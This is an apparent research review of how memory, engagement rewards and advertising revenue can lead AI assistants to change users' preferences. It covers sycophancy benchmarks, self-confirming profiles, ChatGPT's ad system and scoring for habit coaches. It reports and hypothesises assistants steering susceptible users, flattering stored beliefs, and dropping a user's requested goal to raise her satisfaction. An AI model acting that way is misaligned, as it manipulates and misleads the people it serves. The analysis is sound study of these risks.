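*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) describes the ideal personalized agent as one whose policy maximizes the expected value of *R*<sub>u</sub>(τ), where τ is the course of the interaction and *R*<sub>u</sub> is user *u*'s feedback on it. The policy takes the stored profile as an input, but remembering the user is not rewarded in itself. A detailed profile helps the agent give better answers when the feedback rewards only correctness, but if the feedback rewards satisfaction over many months, the same profile also helps the agent find out how to change what the user wants.

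Suppose that only half of the users of the news app in the earlier example would acquire the taste for quiz clips, while the rest would stay at 30% satisfaction. If the app can't tell the two groups apart, ten sessions of quizzes satisfy users (7.8 + 3.0) / 2 = 5.4 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for news, so it has no incentive to steer anyone. If the app can tell from stored profiles who would acquire the taste, it can show quizzes to them and news to everyone else. The average is then (7.8 + 6.0) / 2 = 6.9, so the app has an incentive to steer the first group.

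Memory also lets the app experiment. It could show everyone quizzes for three sessions, record whether the third satisfied them, and return to news for the users it didn't satisfy. This policy averages 6.03 satisfied sessions, barely more than news alone. Most of the gain from steering therefore depends on already knowing who will respond.

But memory doesn't lengthen the horizon over which the system is optimized. An app trained on one session at a time would still open with news, no matter how much it knew about the user.

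### Targeting what moves this user

Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out susceptible users from cues in the conversation, and a stored profile could supply those cues before the user types anything. An assistant could store how the user reacted to one argument, choose one better suited to that user next time, and store that reaction too.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an imagined user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. The assistant learns which explanations this person accepts and offers increasingly tailored reassurance. Each answer might pass a safety check, but together they make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens.

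It is unclear how much personal information adds to persuasion, and two studies summarized by Akbulut and colleagues had different results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had a small effect compared with the choice of model and how it was trained. Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones. Neither study used a memory built from earlier conversations.

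Stored beliefs can lead a model to agree with a user even if it was never trained on that user's reactions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of memories followed by questions. In 200 of the 500 test cases, the question called for an objective answer and the memories contained a belief or trait that might bias it. The median model failed in about 97% of these cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed in 59%. Models failed substantially less often without the memories.

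These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers searched for cases that would make models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad.

### A profile that confirms itself

A profile can also mislead an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone. Suppose a viewer likes crime films and comedies equally. One evening the viewer happens to ask for a crime film, and the assistant stores a liking for crime. From then on it suggests eight crime films and two comedies every evening. All ten appeal equally, so the viewer picks one at random. The expected results after 20 evenings are:

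| | Crime | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Films offered | 160 | 40 |
| Films chosen | 16 | 4 |
| Share of offered films chosen | 10% | 10% |

If the assistant stores only the choices, it now has 20 observations, and 80% of them are crime. If the viewer had asked for a comedy on the first evening, the same procedure would have produced a profile that was 80% comedy. The last row shows the mistake, but the assistant can calculate that row only if it has also stored what it offered.

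The viewer's taste hasn't changed so far, but the profile already seems to predict it well. A guess that the viewer will choose a crime film is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% when the assistant offers an even mix, and it would be right every time if the assistant offered ten crime films. A developer who scored the assistant on how well its profile predicted choices would reward it for narrowing what it offered.

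The viewer's taste may then shift toward crime films. Suppose watching so many of them makes each one twice as likely to be chosen as each comedy. With eight crime films and two comedies on offer, crime's share of choices rises to 16/18, or 89%. The assistant's own offers have made its profile of the viewer partly true. As in Jiang and colleagues' simulations of recommenders, this narrowing doesn't require a long-term objective.

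Li and colleagues warn that repeated choices don't prove that a preference is independent of what the system offered earlier. They hypothesize that memory strengthens this feedback loop between the system's offers and the user's choices. Researchers have measured parts of the loop separately, but measurements of the whole loop in a real assistant are hard to find.

Assistants readily record passing remarks as lasting traits. In Cahyono's (2026) *Remembered as Brief*, simulated users mentioned, during a chat about something like setting up a TV, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the resulting memory notes recorded this. In 45% of trials, GLM-5.3 Flash also recorded a request for a two-line summary of a news article as a general preference for brevity. Some models even saved a preference planted in a web page as the user's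 own.

The notes an assistant saves about a user affect unrelated answers. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three facts that the user needed to know. When memory contained a preference for short, simple answers, the share of answers missing such a fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing, so the user had no reason to correct the notes.

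The stored preference for brevity also led Gemini to make choices for the user. In 38% of the answers about decisions that depended on the user's priorities, it picked an option without explaining the trade-off. For example, when asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, it recommended the train. If the user follows that advice, the assistant could store the trip as evidence of a preference for trains.

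Models are especially bad at recognizing when a stored preference doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, by Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. When a preference should have been ignored, people recognized this 86% of the time, while the four models tested did so 6% to 38% of the time. The models often made what the researchers call a "filter bubble" error, offering only what fit the stored preference when general suggestions would also have suited the request. The researchers report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest of the four had the lowest score, so the pattern is unclear.

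*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions about 20 users to measure irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some of this drop was inevitable because a model without memory has no personal facts to bring up needlessly. A more telling result is that GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting a user's false statements fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, which indicates how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. After adjusting for length, they found that stored memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question.

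Showing the model fewer memories reduces sycophancy, but it can make memory nearly useless. Pulipaka and colleagues tested supplying only memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting reduced the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but raised the failure rate on questions where memory should have helped from 20% to 97%.

### Can people's ratings teach an assistant when to use memory?

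Developers could instead train assistants on people's judgements of how the assistants use memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to stored memories about the person, and the other without. People preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the model to use personal information wherever possible, these figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results may not hold for ordinary answers.

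Automatic judges, which developers often use in place of people, chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the participants did. Training on these judges' choices could therefore produce more personalization than people want. A reward model trained on participants' choices predicted their clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model used as a judge.

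Such a reward model should discourage clumsy uses of memory, such as unwarranted assumptions about the user. It would do less to prevent the self-confirming profile, because participants judged one answer at a time. The viewer has no complaint about any single evening's suggestions, even though comedies have disappeared from them over several months.

### Old entries, and where a preference came from

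Stored preferences can also keep people from changing. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories go stale, and its newer system can revise an entry about an upcoming trip once the trip is over, but preferences have no set end date. Someone who gave up late-night gaming six months ago and never mentioned it may still get gaming suggestions and accept a few. The assistant is then influencing this person even if it has introduced nothing new, because they might have lost interest without the reminders. If the assistant's reward depends on return visits and gaming brought this user back every night, it also has an incentive to keep reminding them.

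Deleting old conversations doesn't necessarily clear the profile. Claude keeps the memory entries it made from a deleted chat until the user removes them separately, and ChatGPT can do the same with its saved memories.

Some newer systems record changes of preference explicitly. *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as five items: the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect. If a user switched from quick solo workouts to long group hikes after joining a hiking club, the system would store one record linking the two preferences. On one version of a benchmark for tracking changing preferences, it reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best competing system.

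None of the five items shows whether the assistant contributed to the change. For the news app's user, the record might list news as the old preference, quizzes as the new one, and "has been enjoying quizzes lately" as the reason. That would be accurate, but it would leave out the two sessions of quizzes that the app served to a user who mostly disliked them.

Most tests of memory likewise treat a changed preference as a fact to track. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), for example, assistants must recall changes in a user's social tendencies or sense of responsibility. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is closer to real use, because each assistant's memory builds up from its own actions and the user's reactions to them. But preferences in that benchmark change after events, and the assistant has to keep up with the changes.

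*Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that could help trace where a preference came from. For each item it stores, the system records the source messages and whether the item was the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. A developer could use these labels to give less weight to preferences that first appeared as the assistant's suggestions. The labels wouldn't show whether the assistant's influence was good, since people often come to like a suggestion on its merits. Developers would also still need a record of what else the assistant had offered.

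### Before and after months of use

A randomized comparison of assistants with and without memory could show whether memory changes people's tastes or opinions. Akbulut and colleagues, who say there is little evidence on the effects of different kinds of personalization, made this comparison in a five-day trial, but they measured attitudes towards advice, not tastes or opinions. Memory did not make participants more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice. Participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice in both the memory group and the group with no personalization, so memory doesn't explain that change.

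Two secondary results point the other way. When the assistant had memory, the number of personal details people shared grew faster over the five days, and they later accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task. Both come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to produce chance findings. The 28-day study by Shi and colleagues did measure a preference before and after, but it varied the topic of conversation, not whether the assistant remembered it.

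Researchers could test the self-confirming profile directly by randomizing the assistant's initial memory. Volunteers who like crime films and comedies equally would each get an assistant whose memory already lists a preference for one or the other. After a few months, the researchers would clear the memory and offer everyone the same even mix of the two genres, much as Google finished its experiments by showing everyone identical ads. If people still chose more of the genre they had been assigned, the profile would have changed their taste and not just limited what they saw.

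## How do advertising and engagement revenue change what an assistant gains from its users' preferences?

An assistant that mistakes its own suggestions for a viewer's taste in films does limited harm as long as nobody profits from that taste. If a studio paid the company running the assistant for every crime film watched, the company would have a reason not to correct the mistake. Companies care about ratings and return visits largely because they predict revenue, and the source of that revenue affects which preferences a company benefits from creating.

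### Renewals, visits, clicks and sales

| Source of revenue | When the company earns more | Preferences that become profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Users renew or upgrade | Wanting to hand over tasks they used to do themselves |
| Engagement | Users stay longer and return more often | Preferring the assistant to friends, books or other apps |
| Advertising | Users see ads, click on them or buy something | Wanting what advertisers sell, especially where they bid high |
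| Commissions | A sale goes through | Wanting more expensive products, and wanting them sooner |

A company turns engagement into money by selling ads, or by convincing investors that the money will come later. A flat subscription instead gives the company a reason to keep conversations short, because each answer adds computing costs while the fee stays the same. The most profitable subscribers rarely use the assistant but value it enough to keep paying.

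Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant why their coffee tastes bitter. It tells them to grind the beans more coarsely, and 20 of them end up wanting a new coffee machine anyway. A second version of the assistant gives the same advice and adds a few true sentences about what better machines can do, and 100 people end up wanting one. In both cases, half of the people who want a machine click on an ad and a quarter buy one. With invented prices, the company earns:

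| | Advice on grinding | Same advice, plus praise for new machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ads, at $4 a click | $40 | $200 |
| Commissions, at $10 a sale | $50 | $250 |

The second version involves no lies, and some of the buyers will love their machines. Subscription revenue stays the same unless the extra sentences affect who renews, but a company that trained the assistant on ad or commission revenue would reward it for the 80 extra people who want a machine, whether or not they are better off.

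### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, may see them, while the more expensive plans have no ads. By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's October announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, reports that ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

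Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. In August, its ad revenue was running at less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users. Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT, reaching the $100 billion goal would take about $12 per person, so most of the growth would have to come from earning more per user, through more ads, more clicks or higher ad prices.

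OpenAI published five principles before the ads started, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Two bear directly on users' preferences. Under "answer independence", OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimizes for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and labelled. Under "long-term value", it says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. The other three are that ads should support OpenAI's mission by widening access, that advertisers do not see conversations, and that users can turn off personalization or avoid ads.

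The promise not to optimize for time spent doesn't cover the number of visits or the share of conversations that concern something for sale. Someone who spends two minutes every morning asking ChatGPT what to buy is there only briefly but sees a lot of ads.

### How the system picks an ad

Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process OpenAI set out in October. Software first turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, then uses them to find possible matches among the ads. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system checks each ad's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and applies the advertiser's targeting and budget limits. An auction then decides the placement and price. A final check can suppress an ad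 that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the selected ad.

*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one advertiser bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the products are 2.0 and 2.4. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50, because 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. An ad that doesn't suit the conversation therefore needs a much higher bid to appear.

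The question of whether ads draw on a user's past chats has no single answer, because it depends on the settings and the country. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a set of answers for users, describes two switches:

| User's settings | Information that can affect the choice of ad |
|---|---|
| Personalized ads off | The current chat, general location and language |
| Personalized ads on, past chats and memory off | The above, plus how the user has reacted to earlier ads |
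| Both on | The above, plus past chats and stored memories |

Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. This probably explains why *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memories are not used to choose ads until the user opts in. The article appeared on the day OpenAI opened ad sales to businesses across Europe. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) lists past chats among the information used to match ads from the start of the first American test.

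When both settings are on, the memory that helps an assistant answer well also helps the ad system predict which users will respond to an ad. OpenAI limits how much information passes from ads to the assistant. Viewing, clicking on or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but if a user asks ChatGPT about an ad, later chats can refer back to that conversation.

### How revenue could reach the answers

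An assistant's answers can affect how much its ads earn even if the ads don't change the answers. Ad revenue per user is roughly *n* × *s* × *c* × *p*, where *n* is the number of answers, *s* is the share of them that carry an ad, *c* is the chance that the user clicks the ad and *p* is the price per click. If a user gets 100 answers a month, *s* is 5%, *c* is 0.5% and *p* is $4, the ads earn about 10 cents a month from that user.

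An answer can influence all four numbers. It can end with a question that keeps the user talking, or bring up a product where none was needed. It can leave a problem half solved, which makes the ad underneath more tempting, or move the conversation towards a subject where advertisers pay more per click. OpenAI's system selects ads based partly on the current chat, which can include the model's own replies when personalization is on.

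By default, the model that writes the answers has no access to the ads, which protects users from answers that praise the particular product shown below. But if its training rewards revenue, the model can still learn to talk about topics that bring in ad revenue, such as coffee machines.

A company can block this at three points. The first is between the ad system and the answer system, where separation keeps advertisers from changing an answer directly. OpenAI has clearly promised that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the responses. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI also keeps control of ad delivery when outside firms bring in the advertisers.

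The wall doesn't affect training, so the model's reward also has to exclude revenue and close substitutes for it, such as clicks on ads or the number of commercial questions a user asks later. The promise to optimize answers for helpfulness covers this, as long as the measure of helpfulness doesn't include such substitutes. The experiments with user ratings showed that a model can also learn to please people in ways that happen to benefit the business.

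The third is the choice of which model to release, and it is the easiest to overlook. If two candidate models are equally helpful in tests, but one mentions products slightly more often and brings in 3% more ad revenue, decision-makers who can see the revenue figures will be tempted to release that one. After ten such choices, revenue would be up by about a third (1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.34), even though nobody had used revenue as a training signal. This is the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, with managers making the selection instead of an algorithm.

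OpenAI's principles contain no explicit rule about release decisions. They put trust and experience ahead of revenue, but revenue could still decide between models that are about equally good, and such close calls are common. A firmer rule would keep ad revenue out of release decisions entirely. The company could, for example, compare candidates only on accounts without ads, where mentioning products brings in no ad revenue. Because paying subscribers differ from free users, the test would also need some free accounts with ads turned off.

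Outsiders have few ways to check whether ad revenue affects an assistant's answers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model tuned to generate ad revenue when they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning. Comparing answers on accounts with and without ads would reveal whether the ad system influenced them, but not whether training had biased the model, because the same model could serve both groups. To detect that bias, researchers would have to count product mentions over successive releases, which also differ for many other reasons.

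OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep advertising from compromising ChatGPT's answers. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* points out that a jarring ad in a sensitive conversation would erode the trust that makes ChatGPT valuable to advertisers. As with clickbait, this incentive works best against things that users notice and dislike. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. Both results suggest that the ads don't annoy users much, but they would be the same if some users had come to want what the ads showed them, since people don't dismiss an ad for something they want.

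### Ads that hold a conversation

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, an ad format that goes beyond a card under an answer (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, the user can explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions, and then follow a link to the company's website. This conversation is separate from the user's original conversation with ChatGPT. The test began with selected advertisers in the United States.

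Separate systems protect the original conversation but not the user's conversation with the sponsor's agent. If the sponsor judges its agent by sales, the agent can use whatever the user says about their budget, doubts and hopes to overcome their objections. A good shop assistant does the same, and sometimes saves a customer from a bad purchase, but a company could test thousands of versions of the agent and keep whichever sells most. Ad labels help, though The Next Web (2026) notes that conversational ads imitate the interface people came to ChatGPT to use.

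In October, OpenAI added a visual ad format to ChatGPT (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). While an image is being generated, a user may see several pictures from one advertiser, which disappear when the image is ready. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the format is meant to help people imagine how a product could fit into their lives. Someone who asks for a picture of a cabin in the snow may not have been thinking of buying anything, so an ad that leads them to buy is more likely to have created the want than an ad shown to someone who asked for help choosing a mattress.

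### Do people notice sponsored answers?

OpenAI keeps ads out of the answers. Some experiments have tested what happens when a chatbot doesn't.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies and tested it with 179 people, who saw either no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and gave higher ratings to replies with unlabelled ads. Once told about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. That reaction makes it manipulation in the sense used here, but a developer who trained such a chatbot on ratings alone would have seen no sign of a problem.

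In a larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had about 2,000 people pick a book to receive. When an ordinary search page promoted the sponsored books, 22% of people chose one, hardly more than if they had picked at random. When a chatbot promoted them, 61% of people chose one. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference to their choices. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten people detected them.

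These are large effects, but people choosing among unfamiliar books have little reason to resist a recommendation. They would probably resist more if they were choosing a car. The participants had also come to pick a book, so the study shows that a chatbot can change which product people choose, not that it can make them want one. A company paid for clicks or sales can profit from doing either.

### Counting purchases

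One argument for ads is that they widen access. Answers cost money to produce, and most users don't pay. Ads let people who can't afford a subscription use better models with fewer limits, and OpenAI also offers a free version without ads that allows fewer messages. Ads can also be informative. Someone planning a potluck may be glad to learn about a grocery delivery service, and a small business with a good product may have no other way to reach customers. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told an industry audience that its ads should be judged by whether they help people get things done, according to AdExchanger.

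In practice, advertisers judge ChatGPT ads by sales. At first they paid each time an ad appeared. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (May 2026) introduced payment per click and described tools that report what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up. OpenAI argued that these signals help it show more relevant ads and make its systems accountable to real outcomes. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that advertisers can now ask the system to direct their ads towards purchases.

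OpenAI is right that a purchase is better evidence than a click that an ad was useful, because people click by accident or out of curiosity. But a system that predicts purchases has no incentive to distinguish someone who already wants a coffee machine from someone who could be persuaded to want one. If both have a 3% chance of buying after seeing the ad, they are equally good prospects. So even if the assistant's answers are completely independent of the ads, the ad system has an incentive to find people whose wants it can change.

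More careful measurement can strengthen this incentive. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 people buy a machine in regions with the ads, and 20 in 1,000 buy one in similar regions without them. A simple count credits the ads with up to 30 sales per 1,000 people, including many to people who would have bought anyway, while a comparison of the regions credits them with 10. OpenAI is exploring regional experiments of this kind with outside measurement firms. These experiments help advertisers avoid paying for sales they would have made anyway. But a system optimized for the 10 extra sales would target people who will buy only if they see the ad, rather than people who already want the product.

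The 10 extra buyers could include people who needed a machine and hadn't heard of this one, people who would otherwise have bought a rival's, and people who were happy with the machine they had. In one early result, two thirds of the extra purchases from the wellness brand Dose came from customers new to the brand. An ad could produce that result by informing people or by creating a want. To tell the two apart, an advertiser could ask buyers a few months later whether they would make the same purchase again, and check how many still use the product. The answers would be imperfect, since people tend to come to like what they have chosen, but they would at least identify buyers who regret the purchase.

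The ad system probably doesn't plan far ahead. If its developers score each ad on purchases in the following days or weeks, the system gains little from slowly building a user's taste for expensive coffee. But advertisers have long been willing to wait for a brand to catch on, and they can run several versions of a campaign for a year and keep the one that sells most.

### Meta, Anthropic and agents that shop

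Meta, which earns nearly all its money from ads, announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for ads. A Meta assistant that got people talking about new hobbies would make the ads more valuable, even if it never displayed one itself. A separate ad system inside the chatbot would do little to change this, because the ads appear on Facebook and Instagram.

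Anthropic has refused to put ads in its assistant, Claude. In a February 2026 statement, the company argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return. The argument applies to the formula above, since more answers mean more ads. But subscriptions also reward return visits to some extent, because people who stop using a product tend to cancel. Refusing ads therefore removes the company's direct interest in what its users buy, but not its interest in how much they rely on Claude.

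Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can make purchases for their users, which makes commissions a more natural source of revenue. An agent that orders the groceries can buy a particular brand without persuading the user to want it, and keep buying it if the user doesn't object. If the agent's developer earned a commission on each purchase, the self-confirming profile from the previous section would also be a source of income. A flat fee per task would remove the developer's reason to favour particular brands or more expensive ones, but not its reason to want more purchases.

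### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

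The Act covers techniques that cause the distortion even if the company didn't intend it, so it can apply to systems that learn to influence people without being designed to. But the threshold of significant harm is high, and the Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A chatbot that used a gambler's debts to sell more bets could well fall under the ban, but an assistant that left thousands of people wanting a better coffee machine than they need almost certainly would not.

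## How should an assistant be scored when the user asks it to change a habit?

Someone who asks an assistant for help drinking less, exercising more or getting to bed before midnight wants to change their habits, and often their desires too. They are asking to be influenced, so a rule against all preference shifts would forbid the help they asked for. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have a tutoring assistant or a therapy chatbot.

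Their paper opens with the story of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She also tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it drops her original request and supports her in eating badly, and she ends up truly satisfied.

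A survey at the end of the year would not reveal a problem. Alice would probably thank the assistant for its support, and unlike the traveller whose booking failed, she has no hidden fact to discover. But when she made the request, she might have been horrified by this outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier or later judgment should take priority, and a developer who builds a coach has to choose a score without waiting for them to agree.

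### Less worry instead of better habits

A satisfaction shortcut raises a user's satisfaction by lowering or dropping the goal they asked for help with. It can work because satisfaction with a habit depends partly on the gap between what people do and what they think they should do. An assistant can narrow that gap by helping a user run more often or by persuading them that running less is fine, and the second is often easier.

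The coach can do this openly, by suggesting that 5,000 steps a day is plenty. It can also excuse each lapse until lapses no longer bother the user, or change the subject to something more pleasant, such as holiday plans, whenever the goal comes up. Its average rating can also rise without any change in users' goals if the people who struggle stop using it.

Good coaches sometimes lower goals and excuse lapses too. A beginner who plans seven runs a week should probably plan three, and people who forgive themselves for a missed session may find it easier to go to the next one. A single reply is therefore rarely enough to show that an assistant is taking a shortcut. The user's behavior over the following weeks is better evidence, because a user whose coach forgives a lapse for good reasons should usually start again.

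### Two coaches and 8,000 steps

Suppose a user who walks 4,000 steps a day asks for help to reach 8,000. One coach presses, earns middling ratings and gets the user to 7,000. Another reassures, earns high ratings and gets the user to 4,200, and along the way the two of them agree to reset the goal to 4,000. With invented ratings, the scores are:

| Measure | Pressing coach | Reassuring coach |
|---|---|---|
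| Average rating out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Steps as a share of the current goal | 88% | 105% |
| Steps as a share of the original goal | 88% | 53% |
| Share of the requested increase achieved | 75% | 5% |

The reassuring coach scores higher on satisfaction and on attainment of the current goal, although the user's habit has barely changed. Scoring against the original goal reverses the ranking, but dividing total steps by 8,000 still overstates the reassuring coach's effect, because a coach that did nothing would score 50%. The last row avoids this by counting only steps above the user's starting level of 4,000.

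Combining measures helps only if the developer chooses the right ones. Suppose the score gives weight *w* to the rating, divided by 5, and weight 1 − *w* to the share of the requested increase achieved. The pressing coach scores 0.60*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*) and the reassuring coach scores 0.92*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), so the reassuring coach scores higher when *w* exceeds about 0.69. If the developer replaces the requested increase with attainment of the current goal, the reassuring coach scores higher at every weight.

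The coach that presses the user isn't necessarily good. It may have got the user to 7,000 steps by making them feel guilty or by exaggerating the dangers of sitting, and a score based on steps would reward that. Its middling ratings could reflect such methods, so they are worth recording even if they shouldn't decide which coach scores higher.

### When the goal should come down

In the sixth week, the user tears a calf muscle, and a physiotherapist advises no more than 3,000 steps a day until it heals. A coach that helps the user keep to this limit scores −25% on the requested increase, because 3,000 is below the starting point of 4,000. A coach that urges the user on to 6,000 scores 50%, so keeping the original goal fixed rewards the coach that makes the injury worse.

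Changing the goal to 3,000 steps isn't quite enough either, because the new number is a limit and the score has to fall when the user exceeds it. If the score is steps divided by the current goal, a coach that gets an injured user to walk 6,000 steps scores 200%.

In both stories a lower number replaces a higher one, and the step data doesn't show why. A developer would need to know the reason for the change and who suggested it.

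Injuries aren't the only problem with freezing a goal. Carroll and colleagues analyse a scoring rule called initial reward, which judges every later step by the user's first state of mind, θ<sub>0</sub>:

*U*<sub>IR</sub> = Σ *R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

The researchers describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot optimized for Charlie's first preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". They also show that pursuing a person's first preferences can leave that person dissatisfied at every later step. This might happen to someone who dreamed of running marathons but turns out to hate the training.

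A fixed goal can also be a poor motivator. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed, impersonal step goals discourage some people, who then walk no more than before or even less.

### Counting the steps after a prompt

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk, and researchers have tested versions of it in a series of trials. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm for a 90-day trial with people who had mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes, so going from 200 steps to 400 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

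The reward comes from a wristband, so making users content with walking less wouldn't raise it. The algorithm couldn't do that anyway, since it only chooses whether to send a suggestion. But the reward can rise without any increase in the day's total walking, because the five windows cover only two and a half hours of the day and a suggestion can move an evening walk into one of them.

People also tire of prompts. In an earlier 42-day trial with 37 sedentary adults, suggestions had less effect the longer people took part. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm a "dosage" variable, which tracks how much a user has been prompted recently. At each decision time, the software multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision time. A single prompt still adds 0.77 to the dosage a day later and 0.17 a week later, and a user prompted every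 time would approach a dosage of 20.

The algorithm compares the expected immediate benefit of a suggestion with an estimate of how much it will reduce later steps at the current dosage, and it usually doesn't send the suggestion if the reduction is larger. An algorithm that considered only the next half hour might send too many suggestions, so looking further ahead protects the user here, as it does with clickbait.

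*NudgeRank* (2024) reports both steps and user ratings for a service that sent daily personalized nudges to 84,764 users of a health app for 12 weeks. They walked 6.17% more than a matched group without nudges. They rated 11.7% of the nudges they opened as useful and 1.9% as not useful, and left most unrated.

In the same data, counting only the people who opened the most nudges would be misleading. People who opened three or more walked 4,445 steps a day, 78% more than the 2,491 of people who opened none. Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who opens nudges, since the nudged group as a whole walked only about 6% more than the comparison group.

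### Rewarding people for liking exercise

A coach can also be explicitly rewarded for changing a user's preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists later step counts, feelings about physical activity, and engagement with the app as possible rewards for HeartSteps. Liu, Cho and colleagues chose feelings about activity as the reward in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), for a trial called ADAPT that they planned to start in autumn 2026 with 150 heart patients in rehabilitation. For about half of the patients, an algorithm will decide twice a day, six days a week, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward will come from a weekly survey of how the patient feels about being active, since people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up.

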